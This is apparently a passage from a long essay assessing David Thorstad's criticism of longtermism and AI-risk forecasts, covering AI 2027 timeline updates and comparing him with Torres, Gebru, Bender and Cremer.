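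In *Human Biodiversity (Part 4: Astral Codex Ten)*, Gaensbauer (2024) shared Thorstad's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where readers disagreed about how fair it was. One complained that Thorstad listed statements outside the range of acceptable opinion without showing that any of them was false. Another thought he had smeared Project Prevention, a charity that pays drug users to accept sterilisation or long-term birth control, by associating it with eugenics. This reader said the charity's founder had adopted drug users' children and seemed to want to spare others from harm. Mathers agreed about the founder's motives but thought Thorstad was mainly worried by Alexander's reason for supporting the charity, which Thorstad took to be that there would be fewer children with bad genes.

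The most concrete objection was that Thorstad had left out context. He had reported, as a troubling sign, that Alexander would appoint Charles Murray, who has written about race and intelligence, as "welfare czar". Alexander was answering a reader who asked what he would do if he woke up as Donald Trump. In the same answer he proposed building Trump's border wall because it was a meaningless symbol that would distract his opponents. Mathers, who mostly defended Thorstad, read the original and decided it was more of a joke than he had thought, though he still believed the names on the list reflected Alexander's leanings. Thorstad should have told his readers that the list was at least partly comic.

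Commenting on Thorstad's update that December, a reader called it unethical to lead with a leaked private email and said the post damaged Thorstad's credibility on other subjects. Thorstad replied that he had labelled the email as alleged and had also relied on other sources. Alexander had never, to Thorstad's knowledge, denied writing the email, and had declined an invitation to comment on its authenticity. Thorstad had left out several documents he could not authenticate and had promised a public apology if he attributed a view to anyone wrongly. He had also credited Alexander for a well-known critique of the reactionary movement.

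A careful reporter would take these precautions, and one commenter under *Human Biodiversity (Part 4: Astral Codex Ten)* on the forum LessWrong called the post "relatively well-sourced, if biased". But declining to comment does not confirm that the email is genuine, and whatever Thorstad infers from the email alone holds only if it is. On his credibility elsewhere, Mathers pointed out that readers can check the arguments about longtermism for themselves.

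The complaint that Thorstad rebutted nothing is accurate, but he was not trying to. He says the series is partly about the harm people do by *debating* race science, as well as by promoting it. Anyone who believes that will not treat the subject as patiently as he treated Chalmers. His position is close to that of the editor who rejected his paper. Both think some views should not get a respectful hearing in print, though they disagree about which ones. So it is fair to call Thorstad charitable towards longtermist philosophers, but he does not treat everyone that way.

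### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, published in 2025 by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, is a scenario in which AI takes over programming and then improves itself to superintelligence during 2027. Thorstad told Haimes that he was "pretty disheartened" by it. He thought its writers were serious people who could have done better, but had packaged the scenario as a story that would spread quickly. When he looked for the research behind it, he found that much of it had not been done or was too weak to support the conclusions. He said that it is easy to persuade people on the internet, and that anyone who does so without getting them to think carefully had better be right, because nobody will catch the mistakes. By January 2026 he was examining the group's timelines forecast in detail on his blog.

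At about that time, the forecasters seemed to be lengthening their timelines. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that they now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s and to reach superintelligence in 2034. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

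Then the forecast dates started to move earlier again. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher in the group, had moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. By this they mean, roughly, that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human team in the world without AI. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given this only a 50% chance before 2029.

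They changed their minds mainly because of a study of the AI company Anthropic by METR, an independent evaluator. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), gives the details. METR spent eleven weeks looking at internal data and interviewing staff. It found that the combined test score of Anthropic's models had been rising by about 29 points a year since October 2025, compared with about 15 before, or 1.9 times as fast. METR guessed that AI itself now accounts for about 80% of the extra speed. On those figures AI alone makes progress about

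1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7

times as fast as it used to be, which Lifland and colleagues say is five months ahead of the scenario. There is a good deal of uncertainty in this. With other assumptions about how hard the test questions are, METR got anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace. It also removed from the public report its evidence that growth in computing power could not explain the change.

The update does not refute Thorstad, because he had criticised the quality of the research and declined to make any forecast himself. He had warned Haimes that sceptics kept embarrassing themselves by predicting what AI would never do. The forecasters have since made some of the same criticisms of their own work. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded that their earlier method had "huge weaknesses". The method extrapolated the length of the coding tasks that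 AI can complete, but they could not say what length would amount to full automation, or whether any finite length would.

But a badly supported forecast can still be roughly right. Thorstad also told Haimes that he did not always see good grounds for expecting radically superintelligent AI soon. The grounds are much better now, and they came from an evaluator's report, not a philosophy journal. Thorstad's paper on the singularity hypothesis came out about three years after he decided to write one, while the AI Futures Project moved its dates back and then forward again in less than a year. A critic who waits for arguments to reach leading journals will often be answering a case for AI risk that is several years old.

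### Who has changed their mind?

By the end of 2024, journals had published four of Thorstad's five papers on longtermism and AI risk. Harris, in *Summary: High risk, low reward*, notes that *Philosophy and Public Affairs* accepted the paper on existential risk pessimism, and *Ethics* accepted the one on moral mathematics. These are among the best journals in the field, so expert referees evidently thought the arguments were sound enough to publish. Publication is weak evidence that he has persuaded anyone, though. If, as he says, most academic readers already had a lower opinion of longtermist claims than he does, the referees who approve his papers are not the people he needs to persuade.

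Effective altruists read Thorstad's work. In *Getting it right (Part 4: Criticism)*, published in March 2026, he counted at least 115 posts on their forum that discussed it. He praised them for listening to critics and even paying for criticism, and wrote that "I do not do half as much" to promote criticism of his own views. Years earlier, when his blog was called *Ineffective Altruism*, he had commented under *Who is uncomfortable critiquing who around EA* that readers in the movement often read his criticisms from start to finish, though he could not say he had never been frightened. In *#18 David Thorstad*, a 2025 episode of their bioethics podcast, Pierson and Gibert told him that they considered him one of the movement's best critics and thought many effective altruists did too.

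None of this shows that anybody acted differently. Thorstad himself has pointed out that Open Philanthropy used to commission academic reviews of its reports and did not always act on the unfavorable ones.

Some readers say that he changed their minds. One, posting as mhendric, commented under the December 2024 update that the blog had shifted their view on "a handful of issues", but didn't name them. Toby Tremlett, who was planning the forum's debates for the next year, asked in the same comments which of Thorstad's posts had changed people's minds or affected what they did, but nobody answered the question.

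Mhendric was also disheartened that Open Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do the most good, had not visibly taken up the papers. The *Ethics* paper criticized the few explicit calculations that longtermists had published. Mhendric had expected them to correct those calculations or produce better ones, but had seen neither. In Mathers's thread the following May, a reader mentioned that the research group Rethink Priorities had surveyed models of future risk and population more comprehensively, but did not say that Thorstad had prompted the survey.

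Mathers had wanted something more official than forum comments. The philosopher Leonard Dung suggested Tarsney's paper *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*. Tarsney finds that the case for longtermism looks strong for someone who simply maximises expected value, but may otherwise depend on debatable empirical claims. Mathers noted that the paper was older than Thorstad's posts, and Dung agreed that it did not really negate them. Greenblatt made a real argument against the claim that falling birth rates will keep future populations small, but only in a paragraph in a comment thread. He expects evolution to push fertility back up eventually, and he thinks some people will want to create vast numbers of digital minds while few will want to stop them.

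Nobody in the thread could name a response from 80,000 Hours or Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving). In his March 2026 post, Thorstad mentions no reply from either organization and no grant that either reconsidered because of him, though the post would have been an obvious place to do so. Chappell's objections and Tarsney's paper on power-seeking, both from 2025, are the most substantial replies he has had from philosophers close to the movement. Thorstad has also left objections unaddressed. Trammell said in the thread that he had emailed him one in November 2024 and followed up in February, and that Thorstad had answered only that he was too busy to consider it.

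Trammell also offered an explanation for the silence. At first, people who knew the literature saw little in Thorstad's papers that needed an answer, and assumed that others would see through them. By the time a reply seemed worthwhile, partly because some of his later arguments were new, most of the few people who had worked on the case for longtermism had moved on. Trammell thinks Thorstad is wrong, and the first half of his explanation would be convenient to believe about any critic. That half is still plausible, since specialists often ignore papers that they think repeat old mistakes.

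The movement's money and attention have mostly gone against Thorstad's recommendations. Pierson and Gibert report that Open Philanthropy increased its grants on global catastrophic risks by 700% between 2019 and 2022, before most of his papers came out. Mathers wrote in 2025 that 80,000 Hours had "effectively gone all in on AI risk". The shift might have been larger without Thorstad, but no one has identified a grant or policy that changed because of him.

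Effective altruists talk less about longtermism than they used to. A forum user called JWS found that only three of the twenty top posts on the subject were less than three years old, and blamed hostile reactions from intellectuals and the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major donor to longtermist causes. Trammell thought FTX had played only a small part. In his view, most of the specialists left because AI was advancing faster than they had expected and they decided that the most valuable remaining philosophy was about AI.

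## How Torres, Gebru, Bender and Cremer differ from him

Four other critics are probably better known than Thorstad outside philosophy. Émile Torres, a philosopher and historian, and Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, think longtermism is a dangerous ideology. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, thinks the AI that longtermists fear is mostly hype. Carla Zoe Cremer, who worked on existential risk at Oxford, thinks the field has poor methods and gives too few people too much say. Their starting points mostly differ from Thorstad's, which is to grant longtermists most of their ethics and check their calculations.

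### Torres and the danger of the idea

Torres, who uses "they", was once a longtermist. They date their time in the movement from 2009 to 2019 (*The Media Is Failing Us*, 2026), and they published a book defending the general idea. By 2021 they were calling longtermism "quite possibly the most dangerous secular belief system in the world today" in *Against longtermism*, an essay for the magazine Aeon.

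They object to treating people never being born as a loss on the scale of people dying, though not to caring about future generations. In *A Harmful Idea*, Torres compares two cases. Joey hides a nuclear bomb that will kill a million people in 1,000 years. Suzy invents something that will prevent a million people from being born in 1,000 years. If only total wellbeing matters, and the lives would have been equally good, Joey and Suzy have done the same amount of harm. Torres thinks this conclusion is plainly wrong. Thorstad, who is sympathetic to totalism, would have to accept it or explain it away.

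Torres worries even more about what powerful people might do if they believed the calculations. Torres's 2021 essay for Current Affairs, *The Dangerous Ideas of "Longtermism" and "Existential Risk"*, cites a warning from the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström. In Häggström's example, the CIA tells the president that someone in Germany is building a doomsday weapon and has a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out humanity, but nobody knows who or where this person is. Greaves and MacAskill sometimes suppose that 10<sup>14</sup> people are still to come. On that figure, removing the threat would save 100 million expected lives, which is more than Germany's population of about 84 million, so a president who went by this calculation alone would destroy the country.

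Haydn Belfield, a longtermist at Cambridge, had already answered this kind of charge in *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'* (2021), a reply to a short book that Torres wrote before either essay. He concedes that many of Torres's criticisms of Nick Bostrom, who coined the term "existential risk", are correct, but says that later writers dropped the assumptions Torres attacks. He argues that longtermists need not be utilitarians, so they can refuse to commit mass murder for the same reasons as anyone else. He also thinks they don't need Bostrom's proposals for mass surveillance, because the main threats come from states and large companies.

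This works for longtermists who recognise moral limits on what one may do for the greater good, but a strict consequentialist has to dispute the facts of the example or accept the bombing.

Avital Balwit, then a researcher at Bostrom's institute, complains that Torres quotes unfairly. The Current Affairs essay makes Bostrom appear to say that reducing existential risk should be priority number one, two, three and four. Balwit points out in *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism* that his sentence begins "For standard utilitarians". Torres replied that they were criticising the view Bostrom set out, whether or not he held it. That is a fair answer about whether the view is sound, but it does little to support Torres's warning, which depends on what longtermists are likely to do. Ozy Brennan says in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, an essay for the magazine Asterisk, that Torres has found little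 evidence of anyone carrying these thought experiments through to their conclusions.

Torres is hostile to longtermism but still thinks that a superintelligence could cause human extinction, whether it escapes control or does what the movement wants. In *Historian Warns That AI Is Likely to Cause Human Extinction*, Victor Tangermann describes a Washington Post article in which Torres argued that a superintelligence could wipe out humanity. In *AI Safety, Explained*, the second part of a newsletter series on the subject that began in September 2026, Torres (2026) argues that the traditional aims of AI safety are themselves "broadly pro-extinctionist". They say that Bostrom introduced "existential risk" to mean anything that would prevent a future full of digital posthumans. By that definition, never building superintelligence would be an existential catastrophe, and an "aligned" superintelligence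 would be one that brings this future about. Torres expects that biological humans would probably die out in it.

The second half of this depends on how one defines existential catastrophe. Belfield notes that Toby Ord defines it as the destruction of humanity's potential, and that Ord wants a "Long Reflection" before anyone decides what to do with that potential. If people then chose to stay human and never leave Earth, longtermists need not count that as a catastrophe. Torres has called the Long Reflection one of the silliest ideas they have come across. Torres might reasonably doubt that AI companies would wait for it, but that doubt is about the companies rather than the meaning of "alignment".

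According to Brennan, Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, possibly a permanent one. In *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, Torres (2026) says they personally advocate only "debate and persuasion" in response to AI utopianism. That October they were in talks with about fifteen academics and activists about founding an institute to oppose the movement, as Torres (2026) announced in *Humor and Dread*.

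### Gebru and the TESCREAL bundle

Gebru came to the subject from AI research. She helped lead Google's AI ethics team until December 2020, when she left after a dispute over a paper she had written with Bender. She says Google fired her, but Google said she resigned. She then founded the Distributed AI Research Institute. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (*First Monday*, 2024), Gebru and Torres ask why so many organisations want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do any intellectual task.

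They trace the goal to seven overlapping ideologies, whose initials make up TESCREAL. Transhumanists want to enhance human beings with technology. Extropians and modern cosmists look forward to posthuman minds spreading through space, and singularitarians expect a superhuman intelligence fairly soon. The Rationalists, a community founded by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, try to reason better. The other two ideologies are effective altruism and longtermism.

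Anuja Jaiswal (2025), in a summary also titled *The TESCREAL Bundle*, sets out Gebru and Torres's historical argument. They distinguish two waves of eugenics. In the first, Francis Galton and his followers tried to improve the human stock by influencing who had children. In the second, in the 1990s, proponents hoped to use genetic engineering to improve people within a single generation. Twentieth-century eugenicists developed transhumanism, and Gebru and Torres say that the other ideologies are closely tied to it. They also argue that the old attitudes survive, citing the community's preoccupation with IQ and support within it for Charles Murray.

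Much of the TESCREAL paper relies on complaints about race science. Thorstad has made similar complaints on his blog, but his case against longtermism does not depend on them.

Gebru and Torres face the objection that an idea's origins do not show that it is false. Statisticians still use correlation, which Galton pioneered, despite his eugenics. Gebru and Torres can answer that they are explaining why people want AGI and why the resulting systems harm marginalised groups, rather than trying to show that the ideas are false. But that explanation needs evidence that these beliefs shaped particular decisions about data, testing or products. Shared intellectual origins and offensive remarks are weak evidence of that influence.

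Brennan says the seven groups disagree widely. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research because he expects AI to kill everyone, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that delaying it will cause deaths. Brennan grants that both men assume that AI will largely determine the future and that our descendants should spread across the stars, and finds the acronym useful for pointing this out. But many effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists. Gebru and Torres acknowledge that not everyone working on AGI holds these views.

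Gebru and Torres's engineering argument is better than their historical one, and it would hold even if the history were wrong. Engineers normally test a product against its intended use. A system for transcribing medical dictation has a known job, so its makers can measure its errors and say when people shouldn't rely on it. A system that is supposed to do everything has no defined job, so nobody can design a complete set of tests for it. Gebru and Torres therefore want researchers to build "well-defined, well-scoped systems".

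One could reply that general-purpose technologies are often useful, and that regulators could test each application separately. A hospital could evaluate a general model for dictation just as it would a specialised one. Such testing would work less well for a model that acts on its own across many tasks, because its makers cannot list in advance what it will do.

The paper treats talk of extinction mainly as a way for companies to present themselves as humanity's protectors while avoiding responsibility for harm they are already causing. Torres's recent writing gives much more weight to the possibility that superintelligence will kill people. People who disagree about how likely that is can still agree that companies should not build superintelligence.

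### Bender and what language models can do

The paper behind Gebru's departure from Google was *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Bender, Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. Much of it is about present harms. Training large language models uses a lot of energy, and the people who suffer most from climate change are often those least likely to benefit from the models. The training text comes from the internet, where some groups write far more than others. For example, OpenAI built the training set for its early model GPT-2 from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and a 2016 survey found that about two-thirds of American Reddit users were men. Fluent output can also mislead people. One example in the paper is a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after Facebook's software mistranslated his "good morning" post as "attack them".

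The paper also describes a language model as a system that "haphazardly" stitches together sequences of words it has seen, based on information about how they combine but without reference to meaning. Bender and Alexander Koller had argued for this view in 2020 with a thought experiment in which an octopus taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns to imitate the messages that two stranded people send each other. The octopus does well at small talk. But when one of the people is facing a bear and asks how to build a weapon from some sticks, it has no useful answer, because it has never connected any word with a thing.

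In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months. It cited *Stochastic Parrots*, and the paper's four authors objected. They agreed with some of its proposals, such as labelling synthetic media, but said the letter distracted readers with imaginary digital minds. They wanted regulators to make companies disclose their training data, answer for their products and stop exploiting workers. In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna go further. They call "AI" a marketing term and say that predictions of doom and paradise both help to sell it. They recommend regulation, organised labour, refusing to use the products, and ridicule.

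Bender's claim about what the models can do has held up much worse than her claims about harm. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers (reported in the newsletter Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). He had found the proof with the company's model Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). It ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Alpöge guided the approach, but *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026) quotes him as saying that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Mathematicians had been looking for a proof for more than 160 years, so Claude could not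 have copied one from its training data, and haphazard stitching would not produce 17 million lines without an invalid step.

Bender could reply that her 2021 paper was about models trained only to predict text, and that developers now train them in other ways too. That is true, but it means the paper has little bearing on current systems. She could also reply that Lean checks only the form of a proof, so a machine could produce one without knowing what a prime number is. Perhaps it could, but if a system can prove the Riemann hypothesis by manipulating form, we can no longer infer what it can't do from the fact that it only manipulates form. People who worry about AI care mostly about what it can do, and a system could be dangerous whether or not it understands anything.

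The proof does not show that AI will seek power, which is a separate dispute. It also does not answer Bender's complaints about energy, biased data or working conditions, some of which become more pressing as more people use the models. Thorstad has declined to predict what AI will never do, so he does not risk being proved wrong in this way.

### Cremer and who gets to decide

Like Thorstad, Cremer worked at one of the movement's research centres. She was a research scholar at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed until it closed in 2024. In December 2021 she and Luke Kemp, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, published *Democratising Risk*. They call the study of global catastrophes vital but want it done differently.

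Cremer and Kemp call the most influential framework in the field the "techno-utopian approach". It combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism, and they object that a person can want to prevent human extinction without accepting any of these. The framework also defines existential risk by the loss of humanity's potential, so people who disagree about what that potential is will disagree about what counts as a risk. Cremer and Kemp say that its supporters neglect established methods of risk assessment and sort risks into arbitrary categories. They also fear that a small, unrepresentative group, convinced that everything is at stake, will recommend dangerous measures on everyone's behalf. They want researchers with a wider range of values and expertise, and they want the public to have a say in which risks to take.

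Some longtermists had already conceded part of this. In a comment under Belfield's post, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, co-director of Kemp's centre, wrote that a community "overwhelmingly from one particular background" should not be steering the long-term future. He thought its work would probably miss important values and would lack legitimacy.

The question of democracy is harder. As Belfield says, future generations have no vote, so present voters may well protect them too little. A vote also can't settle a factual question such as how likely an engineered pandemic is. Cremer and Kemp can reply that nobody elected philosophers to speak for the unborn, and that the public can decide how much risk to accept even if experts estimate the risk.

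In a forum post published with the paper, Cremer said that some colleagues had urged her and her co-author not to publish it, that senior scholars had privately warned them about losing funding, and that they had lost friends and collaborators over the dispute. Nick Beckstead, a longtermist grantmaker, replied that he would not hold such criticism against anyone when making funding decisions. He could speak only for himself, and people who depend on a few donors may keep quiet even if no donor would punish them. Torres similarly says in the Current Affairs essay that three colleagues withdrew from joint projects under pressure from longtermists. In *A Harmful Idea*, Torres also predicts that critics like them will never get a grant from effective altruists.

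Thorstad, who mostly disputes calculations rather than the people and institutions that rely on them, has had several.

### One claim, five objections

In the Current Affairs essay, Torres imagines Greaves and MacAskill in front of two buttons. The first saves a million people alive now. The second lowers the near-term risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10<sup>-8</sup>. With 10<sup>14</sup> people still to come, the second is also worth a million lives, so Torres says Greaves and MacAskill would have to flip a coin.

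Torres would press the first button, because they don't count people who are never born as victims. That leaves the 8 billion people alive now, and 10<sup>-8</sup> of 8 billion is 80.

Thorstad can count future people and still press the first button. Suppose that each century contains about 10 billion lives and that the risk of extinction stays at 20% per century. On his model, surviving this century is then worth 5 × 10<sup>10</sup> lives, and pressing the second button is worth 500. For the second button to be worth a million lives again, the risk would have to fall to 0.01% per century after this one, as the time of perils hypothesis predicts. On the same assumptions of constant risk, the president's 100 million expected lives fall to 50,000, so even a strict consequentialist would spare Germany. If the risk really is about to fall to 0.01%, this objection no longer works for Thorstad,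 but Torres's still does.

The other three would dispute the choice itself. Gebru would ask why there is no third button that stops companies from building the systems that supposedly create the danger. Bender would not believe the 10<sup>-8</sup> figure if the danger is AI. Cremer would ask what method produced that number and who authorised two philosophers to choose.

Belfield and Brennan say that longtermists do not in practice rely on such tiny probabilities. Belfield thinks good policies could reduce Ord's one-in-six risk for this century by 1–10%. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, even a 1% reduction would save about 13 million expected lives among people now living. Given those numbers, Torres should press the second button too. Brennan concludes that the real disagreement between Torres and longtermists is factual. That conclusion was more convincing when Torres seemed mainly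 worried about climate change. Torres now shares much of the longtermists' fear of superintelligence but rejects the future they hope for. Thorstad, by contrast, agrees with much of longtermist ethics and doubts that superintelligence is as dangerous as longtermists fear.

| | Ties to the movement | Premises shared with longtermists | Main target | Could AI cause extinction? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
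| Thorstad | Former institute staff; has taken its grants | Most of the ethics | Calculations and arguments | Yes, but much less likely than longtermists think | Spend more on nearer problems |
| Torres | Longtermist until 2019 | Future people matter, if they will exist | The ideology | Yes, by killing people or replacing them | Public persuasion; a moratorium on AI research |
| Gebru | Critic from AI research | Few | The pursuit of AGI and the beliefs behind it | Treats the question mainly as a distraction | Well-scoped systems |
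| Bender | Critic from linguistics | Few | Hype and the companies that profit from it | Dismisses the idea as hype | Regulation, disclosure, refusal |
| Cremer | Former researcher at Bostrom's institute | Extinction is worth studying and preventing | The field's methods and institutions | Takes the possibility seriously | Pluralist research and public deliberation |
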